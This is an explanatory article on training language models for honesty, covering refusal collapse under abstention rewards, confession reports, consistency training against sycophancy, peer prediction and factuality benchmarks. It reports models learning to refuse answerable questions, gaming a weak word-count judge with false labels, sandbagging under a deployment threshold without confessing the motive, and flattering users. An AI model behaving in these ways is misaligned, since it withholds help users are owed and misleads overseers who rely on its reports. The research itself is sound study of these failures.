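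The total KL penalty for refusing everything is also small. If the original model answered 88 percent of the time, complete refusal has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1, which lowers the objective by only about 0.02 when β = 0.01. Standard RLHF doesn't measure the divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the policy, which would make the penalty grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero.

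Slow learning near total refusal doesn't by itself explain how the model gets there. If every question had its own v, training would raise it for questions worth answering and lower it for the rest, and with a weak KL penalty nearly all of them would end up on the correct side of the threshold. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze, a collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
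- The questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and that part has a limited range of outputs. Pushing down the chance of answering hard questions then pushes it down for easy ones.
- Abstaining is one of the responses the model can choose during training.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and abstaining scores 0. The model is right 90 percent of the time on easy questions, which make up 30 percent of the total, and 20 percent of the time on the rest. Answering everything scores −1.36 per question on average, answering nothing scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 0.18. A model that starts by answering nearly everything can therefore get most of the possible improvement by abstaining more often on easy and hard questions alike. Its average reward rises steadily toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress while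 the model stops answering questions it could get right.

### How GRPO can erase the chosen penalty

Once answers become rare, GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward and leaves only its sign. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

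Training then behaves as if the penalty were 1. A developer who chose a penalty of 3 wants the model to decline questions it gets right 60 percent of the time, but training on these groups pushes it toward answering them. When answers are common, the chosen penalty still determines which questions are worth answering. For questions the model has a 50 to 75 percent chance of getting right, the two effects can balance at an answer rate that depends on group size instead of the penalty.

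Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and generate replacements. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't fix the collapse. On average, it leaves the reward's total effect on the model per generated response unchanged, and it weakens the KL penalty relative to that effect.

### Testing the explanation on real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. They also made the model begin each reply with a token for either answering or refusing, so that they could read the exact probability that it would answer. To rule out GRPO's normalization as the cause, they used a method that subtracts a group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

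The researchers tracked the smaller model on 500 held-out questions that it could usually answer. Within ten training steps, the median chance that it would answer fell from nearly 100 percent to at most 0.8 percent. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped using it. The result was the same in all three runs.

A control experiment showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed that signal and changed nothing else, the median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 100 percent. In the collapsed model, the reward had zero measured influence on training and the KL penalty had almost none, as the theory predicts.

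The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, although it had started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. It refused nearly every question for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again. By the end, its median chance of answering was back to 100 percent, but the average was only 65 percent, so it had not recovered on many questions. A collapse can therefore be temporary, but a developer may stop training before the model recovers.

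These are small experiments with one family of models, and the larger model had only one run. The researchers also built the training mixture to meet their conditions. They didn't test ordinary replies, in which a model can refuse in any words and at any point.

### Separating confidence from the decision to answer

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and gives its confidence c. The system withholds the answer from the user if c is below the threshold. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training reward is

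$$\alpha z + 1 - (c-z)^2$$

This reward combines a bonus for correctness with the Brier score. When α = 1, it equals the RLCR reward plus a constant. Che and colleagues recommend a larger α, because at α = 1 a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gains almost no reward from improving slightly. Damani and colleagues' models learned well with α = 1, so this problem may seldom matter in practice.

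The repair works because every question produces an answer to grade and a stated confidence to correct. If the model reports 10 percent confidence on questions it gets right 90 percent of the time, the Brier score strongly pushes that confidence up, but a model that refuses those questions gets almost no correction.

In simulations with a penalty of 4.5, the best possible policy answered 47 percent of the questions. A policy trained with abstention as an option answered none, and one trained to report confidence answered 44 percent. During training with the new reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of answerable questions rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The larger model reached 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy.

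In these experiments, however, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal activations, instead of the model stating it in words. Che and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more closely than its chance of being right, so the repair might work less well with stated confidence. Their proofs also assume that a program grades the answers, and using a language model grader that gave credit for hedging would weaken them.

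TruthRL objects to calibration methods because a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still say false things about subjects it doesn't know. Withholding low-confidence answers addresses this objection, but the system then uses computation on answers that nobody sees.

### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

TruthRL and KARL's comparison runs used the same ternary reward, but only KARL reported a collapse. Che and colleagues attribute TruthRL's success partly to its penalty of 1, which GRPO's normalization can't distort because it imposes a penalty of 1 anyway. They also think TruthRL's training questions may not have met their first condition, especially when the model had documents to consult.

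The published figures fit this fairly well. When given documents, TruthRL's original Llama model answered 48.8 percent of CRAG questions right and 43.5 percent wrong, so answering gained points on average. In the KARL experiments, the same model started with 38.7 percent right and 55.3 percent wrong, so it could gain by answering less. But TruthRL's Qwen model, working without documents, started CRAG at 30.6 percent right and 48.1 percent wrong, and after training it still answered a third of the questions. A model that loses points on average can therefore collapse, but apparently it doesn't always, at least within an ordinary training run.

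Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for an error. If abstaining earns b and the model has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > b, or p > (1 + b)/2. They trained two small models, a Granite model and a Qwen3 model, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without an option to abstain, the Granite model got 46.8 percent right and the Qwen3 model 67.5 percent.

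| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (2B): right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 (4B): right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose from 37.5 to 50 percent, crossing the model's average accuracy. Qwen3's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and it never collapsed. This is the pattern that the first condition in Che and colleagues' theory would predict, although Jha and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test that theory and used only about 100 test questions.

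Hard questions also make the condition easy to meet. Che and colleagues considered more than 36 frontier models, and at least 33 of them would have scored below zero on a difficult 2025 knowledge test with a penalty of 1. Before using such a reward, a developer can check for the danger by calculating what the model would score if it answered every question.

### Coverage, errors and who sets the penalty

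Even when training works as intended, avoiding errors means losing some right answers. TruthRL measured this by training Llama on CRAG with three different rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 84.6% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 66.3% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced errors by another 3.6 points but right answers by another 6.1 points. The second increase is worthwhile only if an error does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

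The right ratio between the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one depends on what people do with the answers, so no experiment can determine it. A wrong date for Fleming's discovery of penicillin might lose someone a point in a quiz, while a wrong statement about antibiotics could lead a patient to take the wrong drug. Training with one fixed penalty applies the same ratio to both errors. TruthRL's penalty of 1 for an error is the same size as its reward for a right answer, which seems far too lenient for medical advice.

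Both open rubrics and the repair by Che and colleagues let someone set the penalty after training. An open rubric puts it in the prompt, where the model has to understand and apply it. The repair puts it in the software that decides which answers to show, so a hospital could require 90 percent confidence and a quiz app 30 percent from the same model without retraining it. Setting the penalty after training also makes the choice visible, whereas a penalty used only in training is hard for anyone outside the company to discover.

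Users know some things about the stakes that nobody else does, but they aren't always good judges of the risk. The flu patient is already sure that antibiotics work and mainly wants to know how many days to take them, so he would probably see little need for a high penalty. The organization that deploys the model could sensibly set a minimum penalty for medical questions and let users ask for more caution, but not less.

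Whoever sets the penalty should also question the score of 0 for abstaining, which makes sense only if leaving a question unanswered does no harm. If the model tells the flu patient only that it doesn't know, he may well take the leftover pills anyway. An abstention that also sends him to a pharmacist would help him more, but the ternary reward gives both abstentions the same score.

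## Rewarding honesty when there is no answer key

Rewarding a model for abstaining requires a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Often no such grader exists, such as when someone asks whether to confront a friend, whether a city should close its schools in an epidemic, or whether a very long contract has a hidden problem. Researchers have instead tried rewarding models for admitting faults in their answers, for giving the same answer whatever the user believes, and for writing answers that help predict what other models will say.

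### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces two outputs. The first is an ordinary answer, which earns the usual mixed reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. The second, prompted by a system message, is a report on that answer, and OpenAI calls this report a confession. It lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

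A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the answer's reward. Suppose the model has learned that antibiotics don't treat flu but tells the patient to take them for a week because raters like agreement. The answer keeps whatever reward it earned by agreeing. The model can earn a further reward if its report lists "give correct medical information" and states that the answer failed to do so.

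The model could also try to fool whatever grades the report. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this but expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest solution has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Training on the answer's reward favors the trick. In the report, the model can either deny cheating or admit the trick and show how it was done. Denial might also work half the time, so if the judge accepts honest admissions more often than that, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

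A judge should find honest admissions easy to accept, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence. Checking one specific fault is also much easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones. But if a model admits that it falsely claimed antibiotics cure flu, a judge that wrongly accepts the claim would mark the admission as inaccurate and a denial as correct, so training would reward the denial.

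### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested this reasoning by training a model with a deliberately weak judge for both outputs. The prompts set sentence lengths, such as one that asked for a letter from a famous chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of the broken instructions.

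The same judge scored the reports, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the theory, but word counts are a favorable case, because even a poor counter can check a sentence once the report identifies it. An admission that some advice was too flattering would be harder to verify.

OpenAI also used tests designed to provoke misbehavior, such as inventing facts or cheating on a task. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of misbehavior it left unconfessed is higher. That share would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in one in ten.

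In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared the model's reports before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its reports were already mostly correct. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say that the misbehavior had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure.

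The reports got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 percent. In most of the failed reports, the model admitted to wrong answers but did not explain that it gave them to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. But the motive separates sandbagging from ordinary error, so a developer who read only the report could miss the sandbagging.

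Confessions may also be a poor way to detect sycophancy, where a user's opinion biases the model's answer. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to a monitoring system that looks for signs of particular behavior. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, the system often did worse with the confessions than with the model's written reasoning.

### What a confession leaves out

A small independent reproduction used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on a similar word-count task. The model didn't discover the false labels by itself, so the prompt had to tell it to print a count after each sentence. It usually printed the requested number, whatever the true length. Its reports became more honest over 100 training steps, but the reward for them came from a program that counted the words, which amounts to an answer key.

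The model's reports stayed honest when a system prompt mentioned strict reviewers or penalties for failure. When the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it reported only about 3 percent of its failures. In a separate test, telling models without this training to number every word before reporting eliminated most of their false reports. Those models had apparently not checked their work, and were not trying to hide failures.

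OpenAI likewise found that nearly all of its model's failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. For example, a model that believes antibiotics cure flu would recommend them to a patient and then honestly report that it had given good advice.

Confessions also don't prevent bad answers. The patient still gets the wrong advice unless the system checks the report and withholds or flags the answer. If developers subtracted points from answers whose reports admit a fault, the model would lose reward by confessing. The method's main practical advantage is that the judge needs no ground-truth labels, so developers can add confessions to many kinds of training and use them to find problems that the main reward misses.

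### The same substance for every user

Consistency training changes the answer itself. Suppose one flu patient says antibiotics will cure him and another says they won't. The model should correct the first and confirm what the second said, but give both the same facts about antibiotics. A developer can check whether the two answers agree without knowing which patient is right.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on a closely related comparison between prompts with and without the user's opinion. A clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4". The wrapped version adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

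$$-\log \pi(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

where y_clean is the answer to the clean prompt and x_wrapped is the prompt with the opinion added. The target comes from the model itself, so this requires no answer key.

A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), penalizes the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, measured over the text that both prompts end with. The researchers also tried DPO, with the answer to the clean prompt as preferred and the answer to the wrapped prompt as rejected.

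They evaluated the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a user suggesting a wrong option. The table shows how often each model avoided that option.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
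| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

BCT improved every model, by about 10 to 13 points for the Gemma models and 3 for Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with. Accuracy on the ordinary MMLU questions changed by less than two points. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models, but its gain on Gemini was within the margin of error. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini much more sycophantic.

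The source of the target answers also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent.

In both training and testing, the user suggested only wrong options, so the results don't show whether the models also began rejecting correct suggestions. Giving the model the same question from two users with opposite views would detect this, because a model that rejected every suggestion would contradict both.

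Copying the clean answer also suits multiple-choice questions better than conversation. If someone asks only how to treat flu, a good answer may recommend rest and fluids without mentioning antibiotics. Giving the same answer to the patient with leftover pills would leave his mistake uncorrected.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency training also covers questions that the model answers incorrectly, so if a model tells everyone that antibiotics cure flu, the training will teach it to keep saying so when a user objects. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic data by dropping the claims a model got wrong, but they needed labels to identify those claims.

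Suppose a model gets 70 percent of questions right when nobody states an opinion. If training makes it perfectly consistent, it will be right 70 percent of the time for every user. This protects users whose wrong suggestions would have swayed it. But if the model used to follow the suggestions of a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time, that doctor now gets worse answers.

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) tests whether models can verify their own true and false statements about films and books. It makes the same distinction between consistency and accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong about a subject.

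Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompts. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. A relevant fact such as "my doctor also found a bacterial infection" is a reason for the model to change its answer, but an opinion such as "I think antibiotics will help" is not, so someone has to decide which details in a prompt the model should ignore.

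### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction uses the relationship between different models' answers as evidence about the truth. Economists developed it to reward honest reports when nobody can verify them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

Several participant models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. If A_s is the answer being scored and A_t is the answer to predict, the score is

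$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The method adds these scores over all pairs of participants, and over all experts if there are several. An answer scores well if it makes the other answers easier to predict.

Suppose another model has told the flu patient that antibiotics won't help. The expert gives that answer a 20 percent probability before reading anything. The probabilities in this example are invented, and real ones for long answers would be far smaller, but the calculation is the same.

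| Answer being scored | Expert's new probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that a virus causes flu | 60% | +1.10 |
| "It depends on the person" | 20% | 0 |
| Says a week of antibiotics should be enough | 10% | −0.69 |

The method never checks whether an answer is true. The researchers' intuition is that a better-informed model can help predict the answers of less informed ones, including their mistakes. For instance, a model that knows about viruses might explain why people wrongly expect antibiotics to work on flu, whereas a model that shares the mistake is no help in predicting the correction.

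Qiu and colleagues prove that a model can't expect to gain by misreporting what it believes if all the models share the same background beliefs and the others answer honestly. The result doesn't guarantee that honestly reported beliefs are true, and it doesn't cover models that work together to deceive.

In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to build 120,000 preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

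A weak expert can be useful because it has to rely on the answers it reads when it can't solve a problem alone, so an honest explanation helps it much more than a misleading one. The training undid deception that had been deliberately taught, but it had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it hasn't been shown to make a normal assistant more truthful.

The scores were also much more useful in some subjects than others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

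In another test, where at least two of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive participants higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert was less prone to this, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### One model as its own peers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used a peer prediction method to target sycophancy. The method sampled 64 responses from one model to a true-or-false question that included a user's opinion. Each response gave an answer and a prediction of how common the answer "true" would be. The reward came from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for subjective questions.

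Let x̄ be the actual share of responses that gave a certain answer and ȳ the geometric mean of the shares that the responses predicted for it. Each response giving that answer earns

$$\log\frac{\bar x}{\bar y}$$

plus a prediction score, which is highest when the response predicts the group's actual split. Answers therefore earn more if they are more common than the group expected.

Suppose 70 percent of the responses correct the flu patient and 30 percent agree with him, while the average predictions are 60 and 40 percent. A correction scores ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.15 and agreement scores ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.29. If the average predictions were 80 and 20 percent instead, agreement would score 0.41 and a correction −0.13, because sycophantic answers would be more common than predicted. The prediction score has to correct such prediction errors before the reward can reliably favor honesty.

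The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, a sycophantic answer receives a lower reward on average than an honest one when the group is large enough. They don't prove that training will therefore make the model less sycophantic.

In practice, the full reward reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Without the prediction score, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. The prediction score alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, although it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this.

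The method had little effect on three of the five models tested on the same questions. The only other clear reduction was in a model called Phi-3, but the researchers picked that version by hand after looking at its accuracy, which requires an answer key. Each experiment ran once, and the test set had only 100 questions.

Where labels existed, using them also took much less compute. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on synthetic data like Wei and colleagues' took about one eightieth as much, and the model then changed 1 percent of its answers. Mytsyk and colleagues recommend their method for cases where labels are scarce, and warn that it would preserve a model's wrong beliefs. If all 64 responses confidently state the same falsehood, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing.

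### Errors that models share

Using different models as peers would help if they made different mistakes. If five models are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 percent of the time when they all make the same errors.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak peers with more accurate ones could therefore make the remaining errors less independent.

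In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

The same problem appears outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Discussion between models doesn't necessarily help, since *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of some small models confidently agreed on false claims.

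These results don't translate directly into an error rate for peer prediction, because it isn't a simple vote. But an answer that repeats a widely shared misconception can be a very good predictor of other models' answers. This could help explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Agreement can still be useful for training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searched for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. The method relies on what the model learned in pretraining, so it can bring out existing knowledge more easily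 than it can correct a mistake.

### When informed people disagree

Suppose a user asks whether a city should close its schools during a severe flu outbreak. Two epidemiologists who accept the same evidence might still disagree, because one worries more about infections and the other about lost schooling. No answer key can settle how much weight each concern deserves.

Even when a question has no answer key, much of the answer can be right or wrong. On a question about closures during an outbreak, for example, the evidence supports only some estimates of how much closures slow the spread. How many experts hold each view is also a matter of fact. If nine in ten specialists favored closures, it would be false to say they were evenly divided, however fair that sounded. An accurate answer to such a question gets the evidence right, states how uncertain it is, and explains which disagreements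 are about facts and which are about values.

The answer should also stay the same in substance whether the person asking is a parent who wants the schools open or a teacher who wants them closed. Consistency training could encourage this without anyone deciding who is right, but it could also teach the model to give both the same one-sided account. If the model offers its own verdict, a confession could reveal that it left out the best opposing argument, but only if both the model and the judge recognize the omission.

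Peer prediction is less reliable here because its basic guarantee assumes that all the models share the same background beliefs. Qiu and colleagues consider models with different "worldviews" and prove that honest reporting is still approximately the best strategy if the pool of participants and experts is large enough and represents those views. Current models may not provide such a pool because they share so many errors. If nearly all of them favored closing the schools, a well-argued case for keeping the schools open might receive little reward because it didn't help predict the other answers.

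A developer could instead ask the model what share of epidemiologists would favor closure and score its estimate against a real survey. Mytsyk and colleagues similarly ask the model what percentage of people would answer "true", but they score its estimate against the model's own 64 responses. A survey would provide an answer key for expert opinion, and the model could earn the full reward even if it disagreed with the majority about what the city should do.

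## Testing whether a model became more accurate

Developers who change a reward need to measure the result with something other than that reward. Accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, can mislead because a model can score higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

Suppose two models each take a 100-question test. Model A gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 50. Model A has higher accuracy, 50% to 40%. But if the score is right answers minus wrong ones, Model B scores higher, 30 to 0.

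### How the penalty changes the ranking

With a penalty of λ points for each wrong answer, A scores 50 − 50λ and B scores 40 − 10λ. The scores are equal at λ = 0.25, and B scores higher at any larger penalty.

| Penalty λ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | −150 | 0 |
| 9 | −400 | −50 |

B is right on 80 percent of the questions it attempts, so a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer reduces its score to zero. With a penalty of 9, both models would score lower than a model that never answered anything.

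### Short questions with one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that records abstentions separately. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One person wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched.

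A language model then grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that names two footballers when only one scored counts as incorrect, even if it sounds unsure about the second, so listing candidates can't raise a model's score. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

One of their summary scores is the F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to

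$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{right}}{\text{questions} + \text{attempts}}$$

This gives Model A 100/200 = 50 percent and Model B 80/150 ≈ 53 percent. B scores higher, but the formula still rewards guessing. One more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, a threshold of about 27 percent for B. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for errors as an alternative that avoids this problem.

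Two models tested in 2024 resemble A and B. GPT-4o got 38.2 percent right and 60.8 percent wrong, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right and 36.1 percent wrong. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, but its score for right minus wrong was much lower, −22.6 to −7.2.

The test is harder than ordinary conversation because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. The researchers estimated that about 3 percent of the questions had faults, such as two defensible answers. That hardly matters when models score 40 percent, but it would matter when comparing two models that both score above 90 percent. SimpleQA Verified, a later and smaller version, removes some of the faulty questions.

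### An index that subtracts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, built the penalty into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search, after an instruction to answer only if confident. The index is

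$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

so the penalty for an error is 1. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

This changed the ranking of models in the first results, from November 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39 percent. Their published error rates imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49 percent of the questions and Grok 4 on about 39 percent, which puts their indexes near −10 and 0. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16 percent right and only about 22 percent wrong, so its index was about −6, higher than GPT-5's despite its lower accuracy.

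A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues note this weakness but say that no real model came close to refusing everything. The training experiments on abstention did produce such models, so anyone using the index to check that kind of training should also look at coverage.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Model A's rate is 50/50, or 100 percent, and Model B's is 10/60, or about 17 percent. A third model that gets 90 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 5 has a rate of 50 percent, three times B's, although it makes half as many errors as B. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. A user who wants to know how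 often the model will be wrong needs the errors as a share of all questions.

### Measuring calibration

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence on SimpleQA and found that every model they plotted overstated it. In a second test, they asked each question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

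Small samples exaggerate the calibration gap. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers, each with 50 percent confidence, the number of right answers will differ from the expected five by about 1.2 on average, a measured gap of about 0.12. With a thousand answers, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.01.

Calibration on short factual questions may not extend to other judgments. In November 2026, Anthropic had teams with biology expertise work with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model on research scenarios. The company concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work, an error that questions with one-word answers would not reveal.

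### Measuring sycophancy

SycophancyEval, the test set from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 work, mainly adds a user's wrong belief to a question or has the user object to an answer. SycEval (2025) builds on the objections, using mathematical and medical questions and rebuttals that range from a plain objection to one with a fake citation. It counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, as Lee also recommends.

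Models also change some answers when a user simply repeats the question, so evaluators need to measure that rate to determine how much effect a user's opinion has. If a model changes 12 percent of its answers when a user states an opinion and 8 percent when a user only repeats the question, the opinion accounts for only about 4 percentage points.

The usual sycophancy rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Suppose one model initially answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and changes 10 of those answers under pressure, while another answers 90 correctly and changes 18. Both have a sycophancy rate of 20 percent, but the first ends up with 40 correct answers and the second with 72.

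ELEPHANT (2025) covers personal advice, where there is often no reference answer to check against. It compares a model's replies with people's replies to the same requests, including forum posts in which readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. It counts emotional validation, indirect wording and accepting the user's framing as forms of sycophancy. A kind but correct reply could therefore score badly, so the separate parts of the score are more useful here than the total.

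### Testing the reward model

Developers can test the reward model for the problem before they use it to train a language model. In the first *RewardBench* (2024), a reward model passes a case if it scores a verified better answer above a worse one, so guessing would pass half the cases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is harder. The best reward models scored much lower on it and had particular trouble with factuality, mathematics and precise instructions.

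Part of the drop comes from the format. Most of the newer test's 1,865 cases have one correct answer and three wrong ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). A reward model that prefers the correct answer to any single wrong one 80 percent of the time would rank it above all three only about 51 percent of the time (0.8³), if the comparisons were independent. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

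The wrong answer in a pair often differs from the right one in style as well as in fact, so a reward model might pass the test by judging style. *RM-Bench* (2024) took GPT-4o's correct answers to open-ended factual prompts and used a model to insert errors into copies of them. People then checked that the originals were correct and that the copies contained the errors. Only 183 of 519 prompts remained, so the test is small, but favoring polished writing helps a reward model much less on it.

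Checking whether a user's opinion affects the reward model's score requires a separate test. An evaluator could score the same two answers about antibiotics twice, once after a neutral question and once after the patient's confident claim. A reward model that passes may still fail when a language model is trained against it, because a fixed set of answers contains few of the rare, very high-scoring ones that training favors.

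### Where models stood in late 2026

The top score on the AA-Omniscience index was 4.8 in November 2025. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 on a revised version of the test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The revision means the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a change in the questions is unlikely to explain all of the 49-point rise.

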